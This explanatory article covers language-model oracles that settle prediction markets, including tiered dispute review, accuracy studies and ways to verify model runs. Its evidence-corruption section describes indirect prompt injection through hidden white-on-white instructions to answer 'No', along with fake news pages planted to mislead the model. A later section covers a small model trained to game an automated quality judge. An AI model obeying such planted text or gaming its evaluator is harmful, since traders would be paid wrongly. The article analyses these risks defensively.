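# Layered decentralised review of AI-generated oracle answers

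## Why machine-made oracle answers need review

In computing, an oracle supplies facts about the outside world to a program that cannot observe them. Oracles matter most on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together, because programs there hold money and pay it out once some event has happened. Since about 2024, developers have been trying out large language models as a cheap source of these facts. The models make mistakes, and people with money at stake have reason to encourage the mistakes that suit them. Layered decentralised review therefore puts a model's answer through several stages of checking, called tiers, before any money moves. Each tier can accept the answer, change it or pass it on, and people outside the company that runs the system do at least some of the checking.

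### Programs that cannot look things up

Smart contracts, the programs that use these answers, move money automatically when their conditions are met. De Filippi, Wray and Sileno, in *Smart contracts*, trace the idea to Nick Szabo, who in the 1990s compared such a program to a vending machine. The machine releases a snack when it receives the right coins, so the buyer need not trust a shopkeeper. On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for this purpose, a smart contract has its own balance and runs as programmed, without a user in control of it. According to *Introduction to smart contracts*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, its transactions are also irreversible. A contract that pays the wrong person therefore has, by default, no way to take the money back.

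It also cannot open a web page to find out who won an election. Every computer in the network, or node, reruns each transaction and must reach the same result as the others, but a web page may show one figure now and another a second later. *Oracles*, another page of the same documentation, gives the example of one node getting 3 and a second node getting 7 from the same transaction, so the network no longer agrees on what the ledger contains. To avoid this, someone fetches the fact once and writes it to the ledger, where every node reads the same value. The nodes can then confirm that nobody has altered the entry, but they cannot tell whether it was true to begin with. *Can artificial intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) concludes that better models will not remove this gap, because a model also depends on outside inputs that the blockchain cannot verify.

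Prediction markets show this dependence. They sell contracts that pay out according to whether a stated event happened. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025) describes the common yes-or-no form, in which a trader deposits $1, receives one Yes share and one No share, and sells the unwanted one. Exactly one of the pair will pay $1 and the other nothing, so if Yes shares trade at 30 cents, traders as a group are putting the chance of the event at roughly 30%. The deposit covers the payout whatever the oracle reports, so a wrong report pays the wrong people without leaving a shortfall in the accounts. The sums are large. Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on a blockchain, handled over $33 billion of trading in 2025, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026).

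### Why use a language model at all

Older automated oracles work well for asset prices and sports scores, which arrive as numbers from a known source. Most market questions are written as sentences, often with a paragraph of conditions, and until recently only people could apply such rules. Some operators, such as Kalshi, still settle markets with their own staff. A language model can read the rule, search for evidence and give its reasons. Kota puts the cost at about half a cent per answer for a bot built by UMA, the project whose oracle Polymarket uses to settle its markets.

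Early accuracy figures for AI were respectable but not good enough. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 89.3% of a set of Polymarket questions correctly. The people who submit answers to UMA's oracle are right 98.2% of the time. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the gap has very likely narrowed. But accuracy on past questions is a poor guide to how a model will do when someone can profit from its error. That person can plant a false report where the model is likely to search, and test it on the same model beforehand. UMA's position, stated in *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025), is that "AI proposes and humans decide". That leaves open which humans decide and what they stand to gain, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

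### The rain market

Take a market on whether it rained in Paris on Tuesday, with $1 million riding on the answer. Traders have deposited $1 million, so a million Yes shares and a million No shares are in circulation. If the smart contract receives "Yes", it pays the whole sum to the holders of Yes shares. (Real weather markets reach this scale easily. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, reports that Kalshi's climate and weather category is on pace for $1.1 billion of trading a year.)

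Suppose a light drizzle fell on the south of Paris shortly before midnight. A gauge there recorded 0.2 millimetres, and the gauge at the airport, well outside the city, recorded nothing. The market's rule is only that it resolves to Yes "if rain fell in Paris on Tuesday".

On Wednesday morning a language model receives the rule, searches the web, finds the airport's daily summary and answers No. To avoid relying on one model, the operator puts the question to a panel of three. Two answer No, but the third finds the city gauge and answers Yes. A simple panel returns the majority answer, while a more cautious one would ask people to review the question because the models disagree.

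This panel goes with the majority, and a proposer, the person or program that submits the first answer, sends "No" to the oracle with a bond of, say, $1,000. The proposer loses the bond if a later tier rules the answer wrong. Posting the bond opens a challenge window, which Kota says lasts between two hours and two days. Under an optimistic oracle, the design that UMA uses, the answer becomes final if nobody disputes it before the window closes. UMA says that 98% of the answers it receives go undisputed. In this case, however, a trader with Yes shares has seen the reading from the city gauge and posts a matching bond to dispute the answer.

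The dispute escalates the question to a more expensive or more trusted tier, in this case a token-weighted vote. Reviewers lock up tokens as a stake, and each vote counts in proportion to the reviewer's stake. Those who vote against the final result can lose part of their stake, a penalty known as slashing. A UMA vote takes 48 to 96 hours. Suppose No wins narrowly, on the votes of a few large token holders who also own No shares.

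The trader appeals, and both sides post larger bonds. A new, larger panel of reviewers hears the case again, decides that a gauge inside Paris is better evidence about Paris than one at an airport outside the city, and rules for Yes. A small committee that can overrule all earlier decisions then reads the record and lets the ruling stand. The contract pays the holders of Yes shares perhaps a week later than it could have, since the question could have closed within two hours.

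Most real systems use only some of these tiers. Rahman and colleagues expect the typical chain to have an approved proposer, disputes open to anyone, a vote, and an administrator's account that can overrule a defective vote. Courts are the last resort. They could not stop a wrong payout, but they could compensate the people it harmed.

### What another check costs

Later tiers are not guaranteed to rescue the right answer, as they did in the story. Suppose the first answer is wrong with probability *e*, and reviewers correct a wrong answer with probability *c* and spoil a right one with probability *b*. The error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*b*, so the tier helps only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*b*. If one answer in ten is wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes, they can spoil almost 9% of the right answers before the tier does harm. If only one answer in fifty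 is wrong, that limit drops to about 1.6%. So the better the models get, the better the reviewers have to be for the tier to help, unless mainly doubtful questions reach them. Bonds and challenge windows are an attempt to filter questions in this way. Kota observed such harm when three models debated their answers with one another and did worse as a group than any of them did alone.

Each tier also takes time, during which the $1 million sits idle, and the people who staff it must work and lock up their own money. More seriously, every new tier that can change the answer is another place where someone can take control.

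Capture means control of a tier by people who gain from a particular answer. Someone who owns a third of the voting tokens but has no bet on the rain has a worrying amount of power but hasn't captured the tier, and neither has a trader with a large bet but only one vote among thousands. The holder of 400,000 No shares receives $400,000 if the answer is No and nothing if it is Yes, so it can be worth spending up to $400,000 to turn a certain Yes into a certain No. Rahman and colleagues note more generally that token votes can fail when an attacker's outside payoff exceeds the system's economic security, which is roughly the cost of corrupting the vote. Traders have already raised suspicions of capture about some disputed Polymarket votes.

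Adding a tier does not automatically make capture harder, because an attacker needs to control only one tier whose ruling will stand. If the final committee in the rain market is easier to bribe than the voters it can overrule, adding it makes the whole system cheaper to capture. A tier that can only pass questions upwards is safer in this respect, since whoever controls it can cause delay and expense but cannot award the money.

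### Openness as four rights

The usual defence against capture is to let anyone take part. *The End Game for Oracles*, a post by the developers of the eoracle oracle network, calls for every role to be open to everyone, a process everyone can see, and public rewards and penalties. A system can be open in one way and closed in another, so openness here means four separate rights: to propose an answer, to challenge one, to judge a dispute, and to inspect the evidence and the process.

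UMA separated two of these rights in August 2025. Until then, anyone could propose an answer to a Polymarket question. To reduce careless and premature answers, UMA limited proposals to a list of approved proposers, but it still let anyone dispute an answer. The first list had 37 addresses, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. They belonged to employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, and to users with more than 20 past proposals and an accuracy above 95%. Critics objected that the change limited community participation. In the rain market, a Parisian meteorologist who was not on the list could no longer propose "Yes", but could still dispute "No" by putting up a bond.

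The rights can also conflict. Many token votes keep ballots secret until voting closes, so that small holders are not frightened into following a large holder who votes early. This restricts the right to inspect for a few days to protect the right to judge. Anyone may buy a token and vote, but the right to judge is still unequal, because a person with a million tokens has far more influence than a person with one.

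### Three things a tier can check

"Verifying" an oracle's answer can mean at least three different jobs, and a review tier that does one of them well may be useless for the others.

A tier can check that the promised computation was run. The operator of the rain market said that a particular model would answer the question using particular documents, and traders may want proof that nobody typed "No" instead. Cryptographic methods can show that a given web server sent a given page, and sealed hardware can attest that a given program ran without interference. But *Can artificial intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* points out that proving data was delivered unaltered does not prove that it is true, so the model that relied on the airport gauge could have passed these checks.

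A second job is to check that the answer fits the evidence, which means going back to the gauges. This mattered in Paris on April 15, 2026, when the reading from the Charles de Gaulle airport temperature sensor, which Polymarket used to settle bets on the day's high, jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). A similar spike had occurred on April 6, and the two days' contracts drew about $1.4 million in bets. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader made a profit of $21,398 on a $119 bet and that no other weather station in the area recorded the jump. The French weather service reported suspected tampering to the police, and Polymarket moved its Paris contracts to a sensor at another airport.

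If someone did heat that sensor, they did not need to capture any tier of the oracle. Reviewers who looked only at the official reading would have approved the answer. Comparing it with nearby stations would have revealed the problem, which amateur weather watchers spotted within days, but reviewers would still have had to decide whether the market was about the temperature in Paris or the number the sensor recorded.

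That concerns the rule, and it falls under the remaining job, which is to check that the question has a determinate answer. Sometimes there is no answer yet. UMA says that more than 80% of its disputes are about timing, typically because someone proposed an answer too early. It says that only about 0.4% of all answers lead to a dispute over accuracy, though an undisputed answer may still be wrong if nobody checked it. Other questions never get a clear answer. Rahman and colleagues list a bet on the colour of the Gatorade that players would pour over the winning coach at the 2014 Super Bowl, who was drenched twice, in different colours. They also list a market on whether an American strike had destroyed an Iranian nuclear site. The two governments disagreed, and no neutral party could get in to inspect it.

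A rule written in advance, such as a payout for ties or an extra outcome for "unverified", helps with questions like these, while a better model or a larger jury does not. The rain market has no such rule, and its terms do not specify whether 0.2 millimetres counts as rain or whether the airport counts as Paris. A vote between Yes and No will still produce a winner, and that side will receive the full $1 million.

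## How a language model produces an oracle answer

The model in the rain market read a rule, searched the web and returned one word. Working systems put several more steps around the model. *Inside UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot* (UMA, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of one such system, which UMA started in March 2025 to see whether software could do a proposer's work. The bot watches Polymarket questions and gives one of four answers: "Yes", "No", "50-50" or "Too Early". It posts its answers on the social network X while human proposers continue to submit theirs to the oracle, so UMA can compare the two sets without risking any money.

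### From question to answer

UMA arrived at this design by fixing earlier failures. A prototype from about 2024 scraped the web for evidence and was right only about 60% of the time, mainly because it could not reliably fetch current information, according to UMA. The Optimistic Truth Bot began as a single request to Perplexity, an AI search service. Its answers included invented facts, and it did badly even on simple questions such as the closing price of Bitcoin. UMA then added a program to check the answers, which reduced the invented facts but could not supply evidence that the search had missed. UMA therefore added a second method, which finds answers by running code instead of searching.

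The finished bot starts with a router, a small classifier that labels each question as price, sports or general. The router sends price and sports questions to a solver that runs code, and general questions to a web-search solver built on Perplexity. If the classifier's confidence is low, the question goes to both solvers. The router also records each solver's speed, cost and error rate, and picks the cheapest one that is adequate for the question.

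The code-running solver writes a short Python script from a template. For a Bitcoin market, the script downloads prices from the exchange Binance, converts the timestamps to the market's time zone and reads the closing price. For a baseball game, it fetches the final score from a commercial data service. Each script runs in isolation for at most 60 seconds. This method leaves a language model little room to invent anything, but the answer can be no more accurate than the provider's data.

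A question about rain would go to the web-search solver, because UMA's weather templates were still only planned in July 2025. The prompt requires a direct answer with citations, and a filter then deletes every sentence that lacks a link. However, a link doesn't show that the page supports the claim. In the rain market, the filter would keep the sentence "Paris was dry on Tuesday" because it links to a genuine weather summary, even though the summary is from the wrong place.

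The answer then goes to the overseer, a program that checks its format, such as whether the dates are valid, and then its content. The content check looks for common patterns of fabrication and for answers that rest on strained inference, as *UMA's AI Experiment* (UMA, 2025) describes. If the answer fails, the overseer sends back a hint, such as "missing citation" or "timezone wrong", which the router adds to the next prompt. After four failed rounds, the bot marks the market "Too Early", waits five minutes and starts again.

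The bot runs only after a human has proposed an answer, because UMA takes a human proposal as a sign that the evidence exists. People can also be faster, since a fan in the stadium can propose the final score before any data service has it.

### Why declining to answer matters

Since an undisputed answer becomes final, a wrong guess can pay the wrong people, while a late answer only causes delay.

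A proposer that posts a bond has its own financial reason to hold back when it is unsure. Suppose it earns $5 for an accepted answer and loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and that someone catches every mistake. If *p* is the chance of being right, proposing is profitable on average only when 5*p* is greater than 1,000(1 − *p*), so *p* must exceed 99.5%, and a bot that is 95% sure should wait. In practice some mistakes go unnoticed, so a proposer can profit at lower confidence, but this does not protect traders from wrong answers.

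Kota's thesis suggests how much abstention can raise accuracy. Kota put 1,189 settled questions from Kalshi to three models and ranked the questions by whether the models agreed and how confident they were. The best method of combining the models' answers was right on 83.4% of all the questions and on 97.87% of the 47% ranked most certain. That implies roughly 70% accuracy on the rest. Abstaining therefore raised accuracy by separating the easy questions from the hard ones, not by improving the models. Someone still had to answer the hard questions.

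The sorting depends on a good signal of doubt, and the wording of a question is a poor one. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave four models the rules of 549 Polymarket events that users had disputed and 549 that they had not. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, told the disputed events from the others with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues attribute most disputes to later events, such as conflicting reports or a slow official confirmation. A bot therefore needs to look at the evidence before it decides whether to abstain.

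UMA's bot abstains by answering "Too Early" both when an event has not finished and when four rounds have failed for some other reason, so the answer does not distinguish between the two. Waiting another five minutes may well turn up a missing football score, but it will not make the two Paris rain gauges agree. For that market, "the sources conflict" would be a more useful answer for the people who have to take over.

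### Market prices as a check

The overseer also marks the bot's answer as unsafe if Polymarket's price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite outcome. This test relies on traders noticing when a data feed has gone wrong. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* describes a 2019 case in which an oracle reported a wrong exchange rate for the Korean won because of an error in its data feed, and traders exploited the error before anyone caught it.

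But the test also makes the bot's answer depend on people who have bet on it. If Yes shares in the rain market trade at 90 cents, the bot cannot return "No", whatever the gauges show. Someone who holds Yes shares could block a correct "No" by buying more of them until the price passes 85 cents. This would be expensive in a busy market, where other traders would gladly sell at the inflated price, but it could be cheap in a market with few traders. Gensyn, a company developing its own oracle, argues that the first answer should be a neutral report that depends on the facts and evidence and not on who has bet on what, a condition the 85% rule plainly breaks.

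A price can only veto an answer, not supply one, but the retries after each veto still push the answer towards the price. Suppose that the price wrongly favours Yes, that the solver gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and that each attempt is independent. The overseer rejects every "No" and asks again, but accepts the first "Yes". The chance of at least one "Yes" in four rounds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, more than triple the original error rate. After five minutes' sleep the process starts again. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because a model that reads the same pages tends to repeat itself, so real attempts are not independent.

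Relying on market prices is also circular, because traders bet partly on what the oracle will report, not only on what happened. *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, an essay by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall on the website of the venture-capital firm a16z crypto, makes this point about unreliable settlement. UMA's bot worsens the problem by waiting for a human proposal. Once a proposer has submitted "No" and traders expect it to stand, the price of No shares is likely to jump, and the overseer will then treat "Yes" as unsafe. The bot, which UMA runs alongside human proposers for comparison, can therefore end up copying them. UMA was also looking into starting the bot automatically once the odds passed some threshold, which would tie it even more closely to the traders.

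When the solver's answer clashes with the price, sending it to a person would be better than sending it back to the solver. This would catch the same faulty feeds without giving the solver repeated chances to change a correct answer. A trader could still cause delay by moving the price, but could not make a false report more likely this way.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The 89.3% score for GPT-4o comes from a test at Chainlink, a company best known for supplying price data to blockchains. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025) describes a simple oracle that rewrote each question with explicit dates, collected the full text of relevant web pages and had the model extract an answer with its reasoning. The test covered 1,660 settled Polymarket markets. The oracle correctly answered 99.7% of the sports questions, 85.0% of the cryptocurrency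 questions and 84.3% of the politics questions.

Many of the errors involved time or counting. The system had trouble with questions such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, because journalists seldom report such counts. Spelling out the dates in the question helped.

These scores may overstate how accurate a bot would be in practice. Vass and colleagues used only markets with more than $100,000 of trading, which tend to concern events that the press covers well, but a deployed bot would also handle small markets with little coverage. The markets had already settled, so GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the outcomes, and Vass and colleagues do not say whether they excluded such cases. Some of the web pages may also have reported how Polymarket settled the question.

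Kota guarded against both problems by using only markets that closed from May 2025 onwards, and only web pages from no later than a day after the outcome. Single models then scored between 81% and 82%. (The thesis calls its OpenAI model GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables.) These scores are lower than Chainlink's, but this doesn't prove that memory had inflated Chainlink's, because Kota also used different questions and models. Kota's scores look less impressive given that a program that always answered "No" would have been right 59% of the time. On the 27 questions about climate and weather, the best single model was right 78% of the time.

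A June 2025 post gives two UMA figures for the accuracy of its own bot: "upwards of 90%" in the summary and about 78% further down. The figures differ mostly because they cover different markets.

| Accuracy | Markets covered |
|---|---|
| About 78% | All types, including 50-50 and "Too Early" |
| "Upwards of 90%" | "Real prediction markets", with no further definition |
| About 95% | Clear Yes-or-No cases only |
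| 99.3% | Sports and asset prices |
| 72% | Whether someone will say a given word, leaving out "Too Early" |

Even the 95% has two possible meanings. In early June, UMA said it left out markets whose final result was 50-50 or "Too Early". At the end of the month, it contrasted the 95% with a total that included "premature or low-confidence proposals", which suggests it chose which markets to leave out by the bot's answer, not the final result. If so, and if every abstention counted as an error in the 78%, then out of 100 markets the bot abstained on 18 and gave a firm answer on about 82. It got 78 of those right and 4 wrong, and only the 4 wrong answers could have misdirected money.

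The human benchmark of 98.2% is less reliable than it looks because, according to UMA, it is the share of answers that nobody disputed. Some undisputed answers may be wrong, and a proposer who names the correct winner an hour too early can be disputed. The 2025 figures therefore do not establish how far the bot was behind people.

Newer models do better than older ones. Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 markets that had gone through a dispute, which should make them harder than average. They asked each model three times, told it to use only information from before UMA's decision, and took the majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's final result in 89.6% of the markets, Qwen Max in 89.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0% and GPT-4o in 78.4%. The newer models were also more consistent. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96% of the markets, compared with 64% for GPT-4o.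 But the scores measure agreement with UMA's decision, so a model that correctly disagreed with a bad vote was marked wrong. All five models are now old, and current ones would very likely score higher on the same questions, provided that nobody had interfered with the evidence.

UMA's bot staked no money on its answers in July 2025, and UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (November 2025) does not mention it. Under the update, a bot would need at least five proposals in the previous six months, with an accuracy of 95% or more, to propose on restricted markets. A bot that answered every question and was right 78% of the time would fail, though one that answered only when confident might just pass. Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist Address Standards* mentions occasional disputes over proposals from bots with programming errors, so some automated proposers are already operating. They risk money by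 posting bonds, but the guide does not specify whether any of them uses a language model.

### Corrupting the evidence

A model can reason perfectly and still give a wrong answer if someone has altered what it reads. The temperature spikes at Charles de Gaulle airport in April 2026 are the clearest example so far, although reports at the time left the cause unproven. WMOT (2026) reports that a trader bet $119 on April 15 that the temperature would pass 64°F (about 18°C). The $21,398 profit means that the shares cost about half a cent each, so other traders had put the chance at roughly 1 in 180.

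The circumstances were suspicious in other ways. Both spikes came in the evening, and a handful of new Polymarket accounts won large bets on the two days, according to DL News. Insurance Journal found that each day's contract drew more than double the usual betting volume. Météo-France, the national weather service, sent technicians to inspect the station before complaining to the police. It told DL News that the complaint was based partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reports that a French weather association suspected a betting scam.

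The kind of weather script UMA had planned would have fetched the false peak of 21.9°C and returned it without flagging it. The 85% rule would probably not have stopped it, because traders knew which sensor would settle the market. Once the reading was public, they had reason to price the shares on that reading rather than on the actual weather.

Online sources are easier to tamper with than an instrument at an airport. Hall describes a market on territorial control in Ukraine that depended on a particular online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result. An attacker in the rain market could set up a page that looks like a local news site and report that Tuesday was dry. UMA's web-search solver reads blogs and social media as well as established outlets, and the false report would pass the citation filter because it comes with a link.

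Hall proposes fixing the model, the prompt and the permitted sources publicly before trading begins. Traders could inspect them in advance, and nobody could bribe the model or swap it for another. Anyone trying to corrupt the model's training data would have to act long before the market opened and could not be sure of success. Hall concedes that someone could still plant stories in the permitted sources, and that this may be feasible with smaller outlets. Publication also lets an attacker rehearse a false story on the exact model and prompt, a drawback the essay does not discuss. UMA's public logs, which include the bot's prompts, help an attacker in the same way, though they also help honest traders find mistakes worth disputing.

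A web page can also carry instructions instead of false facts. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The model receives its task and the retrieved pages as one text, and it does not reliably tell them apart. Someone could hide an instruction to ignore other sources and answer "No" in a page about Paris weather by writing it in white on a white background. Developers can strip out hidden text, or have one model extract only dates and measurements before another applies the rule, but these measures only reduce the risk. Chainlink's test system collected whole pages instead of short excerpts, which gives a model more context but also leaves more room for hidden instructions. None of the accuracy tests above included deliberately planted hostile pages.

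### Why later tiers can miss it

Human reviewers are a good defence against hidden instructions because they have no reason to follow text they cannot see. A second model that reads the same page may follow the instructions as the first did. False facts are harder to deal with because they can mislead both people and models.

Suppose that the evidence is corrupt in a share *s* of markets and misleads everyone who relies on it. When the evidence is sound, each tier misreads it with probability *m*, independently of the others, and the final answer is wrong only if all *k* tiers misread it. The overall error rate is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*ᵏ. If *s* is 1% and *m* is 10%, one tier gives an error rate of 10.9%, two give about 2% and three give 1.1%. Adding more tiers cannot bring the rate below 1% unless a reviewer looks at different evidence. Ten websites that all repeat the airport's reading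 count as one source.

Reviewers may also lack the authority to use what they find. Hall gives the example of a market on when a US government shutdown would end. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the market's rule relied on the Office of Personnel Management's website, which did not show the change until November 13. Traders who had picked the 12th lost, although anyone could check the signing date. Evidence can also arrive too late to use. News of Météo-France's complaint came out about a week after the second spike, when even a two-day challenge window would have closed.

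Much of the remedy therefore has to be in the market's rule before trading begins. Gensyn notes that using more sources costs more, and that honest sources will sometimes disagree, as the two rain gauges did. But a rule that took the median of three stations would have excluded the spike at Charles de Gaulle, which no other station in the area recorded, so someone would have had to heat two sensors at once to win the same bet.

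## Checking that the promised model was actually run

Better rules and sources help only if the operator runs the promised model on them. When the operator of the rain market publishes "No", traders cannot tell whether the answer came from that model, from a cheaper one, or from a run that left out the page with the city gauge.

A check has to look at the computation, because judging the quality of the answer can miss a substituted model. In *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts), to score well with an automated judge of answer quality. It scored 0.89, compared with 0.91 for an honest model with 70 billion, although human evaluators gave the small model 0.52 and the large one 0.88. The small model also cost a ninth as much to run.

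The checker tests whether the answer *y* equals *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*), the model's output given the weights *W*, the whole input *x* and the random seed *r*. The operator fixes the weights and input by publishing a commitment, a short fingerprint that stops matching if anyone changes a single number. The input has to include the retrieved pages, because a checker who searches again later may find different ones.

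The seed matters because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model answers "No" one time in ten, an operator who controls the seed can run it 22 times for a 90% chance of at least one "No", and every run will be genuine. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) prevents this by deriving the seed from a number that the client supplies.

### Running the model again

The simplest check is for someone else to run the same model on the same input. If the results differ, a smart contract has to decide who is right, but it cannot run a language model itself. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed for ordinary programs. If two parties start from the same input and finish with different outputs, their computations must first differ at some step, so a referee only has to find that step and run it.

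Two parties run the same computation of one million steps, and each records a fingerprint of its intermediate numbers after every step. They agree at step 0 and disagree at step 1,000,000, so the referee asks both for their fingerprint at step 500,000. If those differ, the error lies in the first half. If the fingerprints then match at step 250,000 and differ at step 375,000, the error lies in the 125,000 steps between them. Each question halves the range, and since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, 20 questions are enough to isolate one step. The parties agree on that step's inputs and disagree on its output, so the referee does that one calculation and sees who is wrong. A cheat can lie about the fingerprints, but this only moves the dispute to another step that the cheat cannot defend.

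Real systems divide the work into larger pieces. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) broke four models into 1,000 to 5,000 operations each, such as a matrix multiplication, and needed 11 to 13 rounds of halving. A dispute used about 2 million units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work, which would cost about $42 at 7 billionths of an ether per unit and $3,000 per ether. The challenger also had to redo work equal to 0.39 to 1.24 passes through the model. When nobody disputes the result, there is almost no overhead, since the necessary settings slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by only 0.3%. The check also adds little delay to a prediction market that already has a challenge window.

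The method gives the right output as long as at least one party is honest. If all of them lie, the referee accepts a false output, so someone honest needs the weights, the hardware and a reason to check the output. In the rain market, a holder of Yes shares has an obvious reason, but the reward alone may not be enough to motivate a checker. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) shows that a dishonest proposer can use a second account to win the dispute and collect the reward.

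### When honest machines disagree

The halving search assumes that two honest machines get identical numbers, but graphics processors (GPUs), which usually run these models, often do not. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums into parts that it computes at the same time, and different GPUs combine the parts in different orders.

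A dispute could then end at a step where both parties worked honestly, and the referee would penalise one of them. Rounding can also change the answer. If "Yes" and "No" are nearly tied, a tiny difference can flip the choice, which affects every later word.

Deterministic execution removes the problem by making every machine add numbers in the same order. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that still does independent sums in parallel but performs the additions within each sum in a fixed sequence. On Nvidia's A100 GPUs, this made a Llama model with 1 billion parameters 58% slower and one with 8 billion 98% slower. The library works only for models that fit on a single GPU. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service built on the same principle. Its runs are bit-for-bit identical, and others repeat them only if there is a dispute. Solberg instead converts the model to whole-number arithmetic with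 exact rounding rules, so the order of addition no longer matters.

Yao and colleagues accept small differences instead. They measured how far honest GPUs diverge at each operation and allow results within that range. Attackers who stayed within these limits never changed a model's output, but up to 2.4% of attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded under looser limits derived from rounding theory. However, the tighter limits require a small committee with an honest majority to rerun the final operation and vote. This reintroduces a vote that someone could capture, although outsiders can repeat the arithmetic being voted on.

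### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can isolate a program from the owner of the computer it runs on. The chip takes a fingerprint of the program, runs it, and signs a report, called an attestation, that ties the fingerprint to the question and the answer. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, which is quick and requires no copy of the model. Chan and colleagues estimate that the protection slows a model by 15–20%. Users must also trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip, and researchers have broken such protections, notably with the Foreshadow attack on Intel processors in 2018.

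A fingerprint of the program also does not necessarily cover the weights. In the design by Chan and colleagues, the program loads the weights after it starts, and the signed report includes fingerprints of the question and answer but not of the weights. Unless the program itself checks the weights, an operator could load different ones and still obtain a valid report.

Chan and colleagues at the company DGrid AI combine attestation with the other two methods. The user receives an attested answer in about half a second, but it remains provisional. Anyone who reruns the model and gets a different result can start a dispute, which narrows to one layer of the model and then to one matrix multiplication. A random draw also selects up to 1% of cases for a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that the computation was correct. These extra checks guard against someone breaking the hardware and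 forging a signature. A contract with $1 million at stake should therefore wait for the challenge window to close before it pays.

The headline results are an average of 0.8 seconds and $0.07 per query, compared with more than 1,200 seconds and about $45 for proving every answer. They come from a simulation, not from real secure GPUs, and they do not fit Chan and colleagues' formula for the average, which adds the time or cost of a proof multiplied by the share of answers proved. If 1% of answers were proved, the proofs alone would add 12 seconds and $0.45 per query. The published algorithm could reduce this, because it proves only one answer from each batch it selects. But if it selected 1% of batches of 50, its chance of checking any particular false answer would be only 1 in 5,000.

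Random checks work better against operators who cheat to save money than against those who have bet on the answer. Chan and colleagues' condition for deterrence is (1 − *p*)*G* < *pL*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *G* the gain from cheating and *L* the penalty. An operator who saves a few cents by using a cheaper model is easy to deter. One who holds 400,000 No shares stands to gain $400,000, so with a 1% chance of detection the penalty would have to exceed $39.6 million. A trader on the other side who reruns the model is much better protection, because the rerun brings *p* close to 1.

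### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check the run without repeating it or trusting a chip. The prover expresses the run as a huge set of equations linking the committed weights, the input, every intermediate number and the answer, and must then answer random challenges about them. The main tool, sumcheck, reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds, and matrix multiplication consists of such sums. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, as in the halving search, but sumcheck doesn't need a second party who knows the right result, because a false claim will almost certainly fail a random test. For steps that are awkward to write as equations, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table. "Zero-knowledge" means that the proof reveals nothing about private data such as the weights, though some similar proofs lack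 this property.

The obstacle has been the amount of computation that proofs require. *Cognitive oracles* (Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto, 2026) reports that proving one run of an image classifier with 23,365 parameters took between 1,085 and 1,895 seconds of processor time. Large language models have more than a million times as many parameters. Proof systems designed for language models are far more efficient. The figure for zkLLM below comes from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), and the others come from Solberg. Each system ran on one GPU, but the type of GPU varied. A token is a word or part of a word.

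| System | Parameters | Tokens proved | Time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | No |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 16,384 | 398 seconds | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | 24 windows of 1,024 | About 220 seconds | Yes |

Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. Producing it takes 41 to 50 times as much computing time as running the model without a proof, but the cost is trivial beside a $1 million market, and Chan and colleagues' assumption that proofs are too expensive for routine use no longer holds. One processor core can check the proof in 19 seconds, but at 134.8 mebibytes it is far too big for a smart contract to check. People outside the blockchain would have to check it and dispute a bad one, at least until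 Solberg finishes a second proof that compresses the first.

Sable also proves the computation of a whole-number version of the model, which differs slightly from the original. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this version picked the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. An oracle's operator would need to announce that version, run it and measure its accuracy.

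FlashProve, from the AI company Anthropic, checks only one token by default. That could be enough for an oracle, since "Yes" or "No" can be a single token. However, a 1,024-token window holds only about 750 words of rule and evidence.

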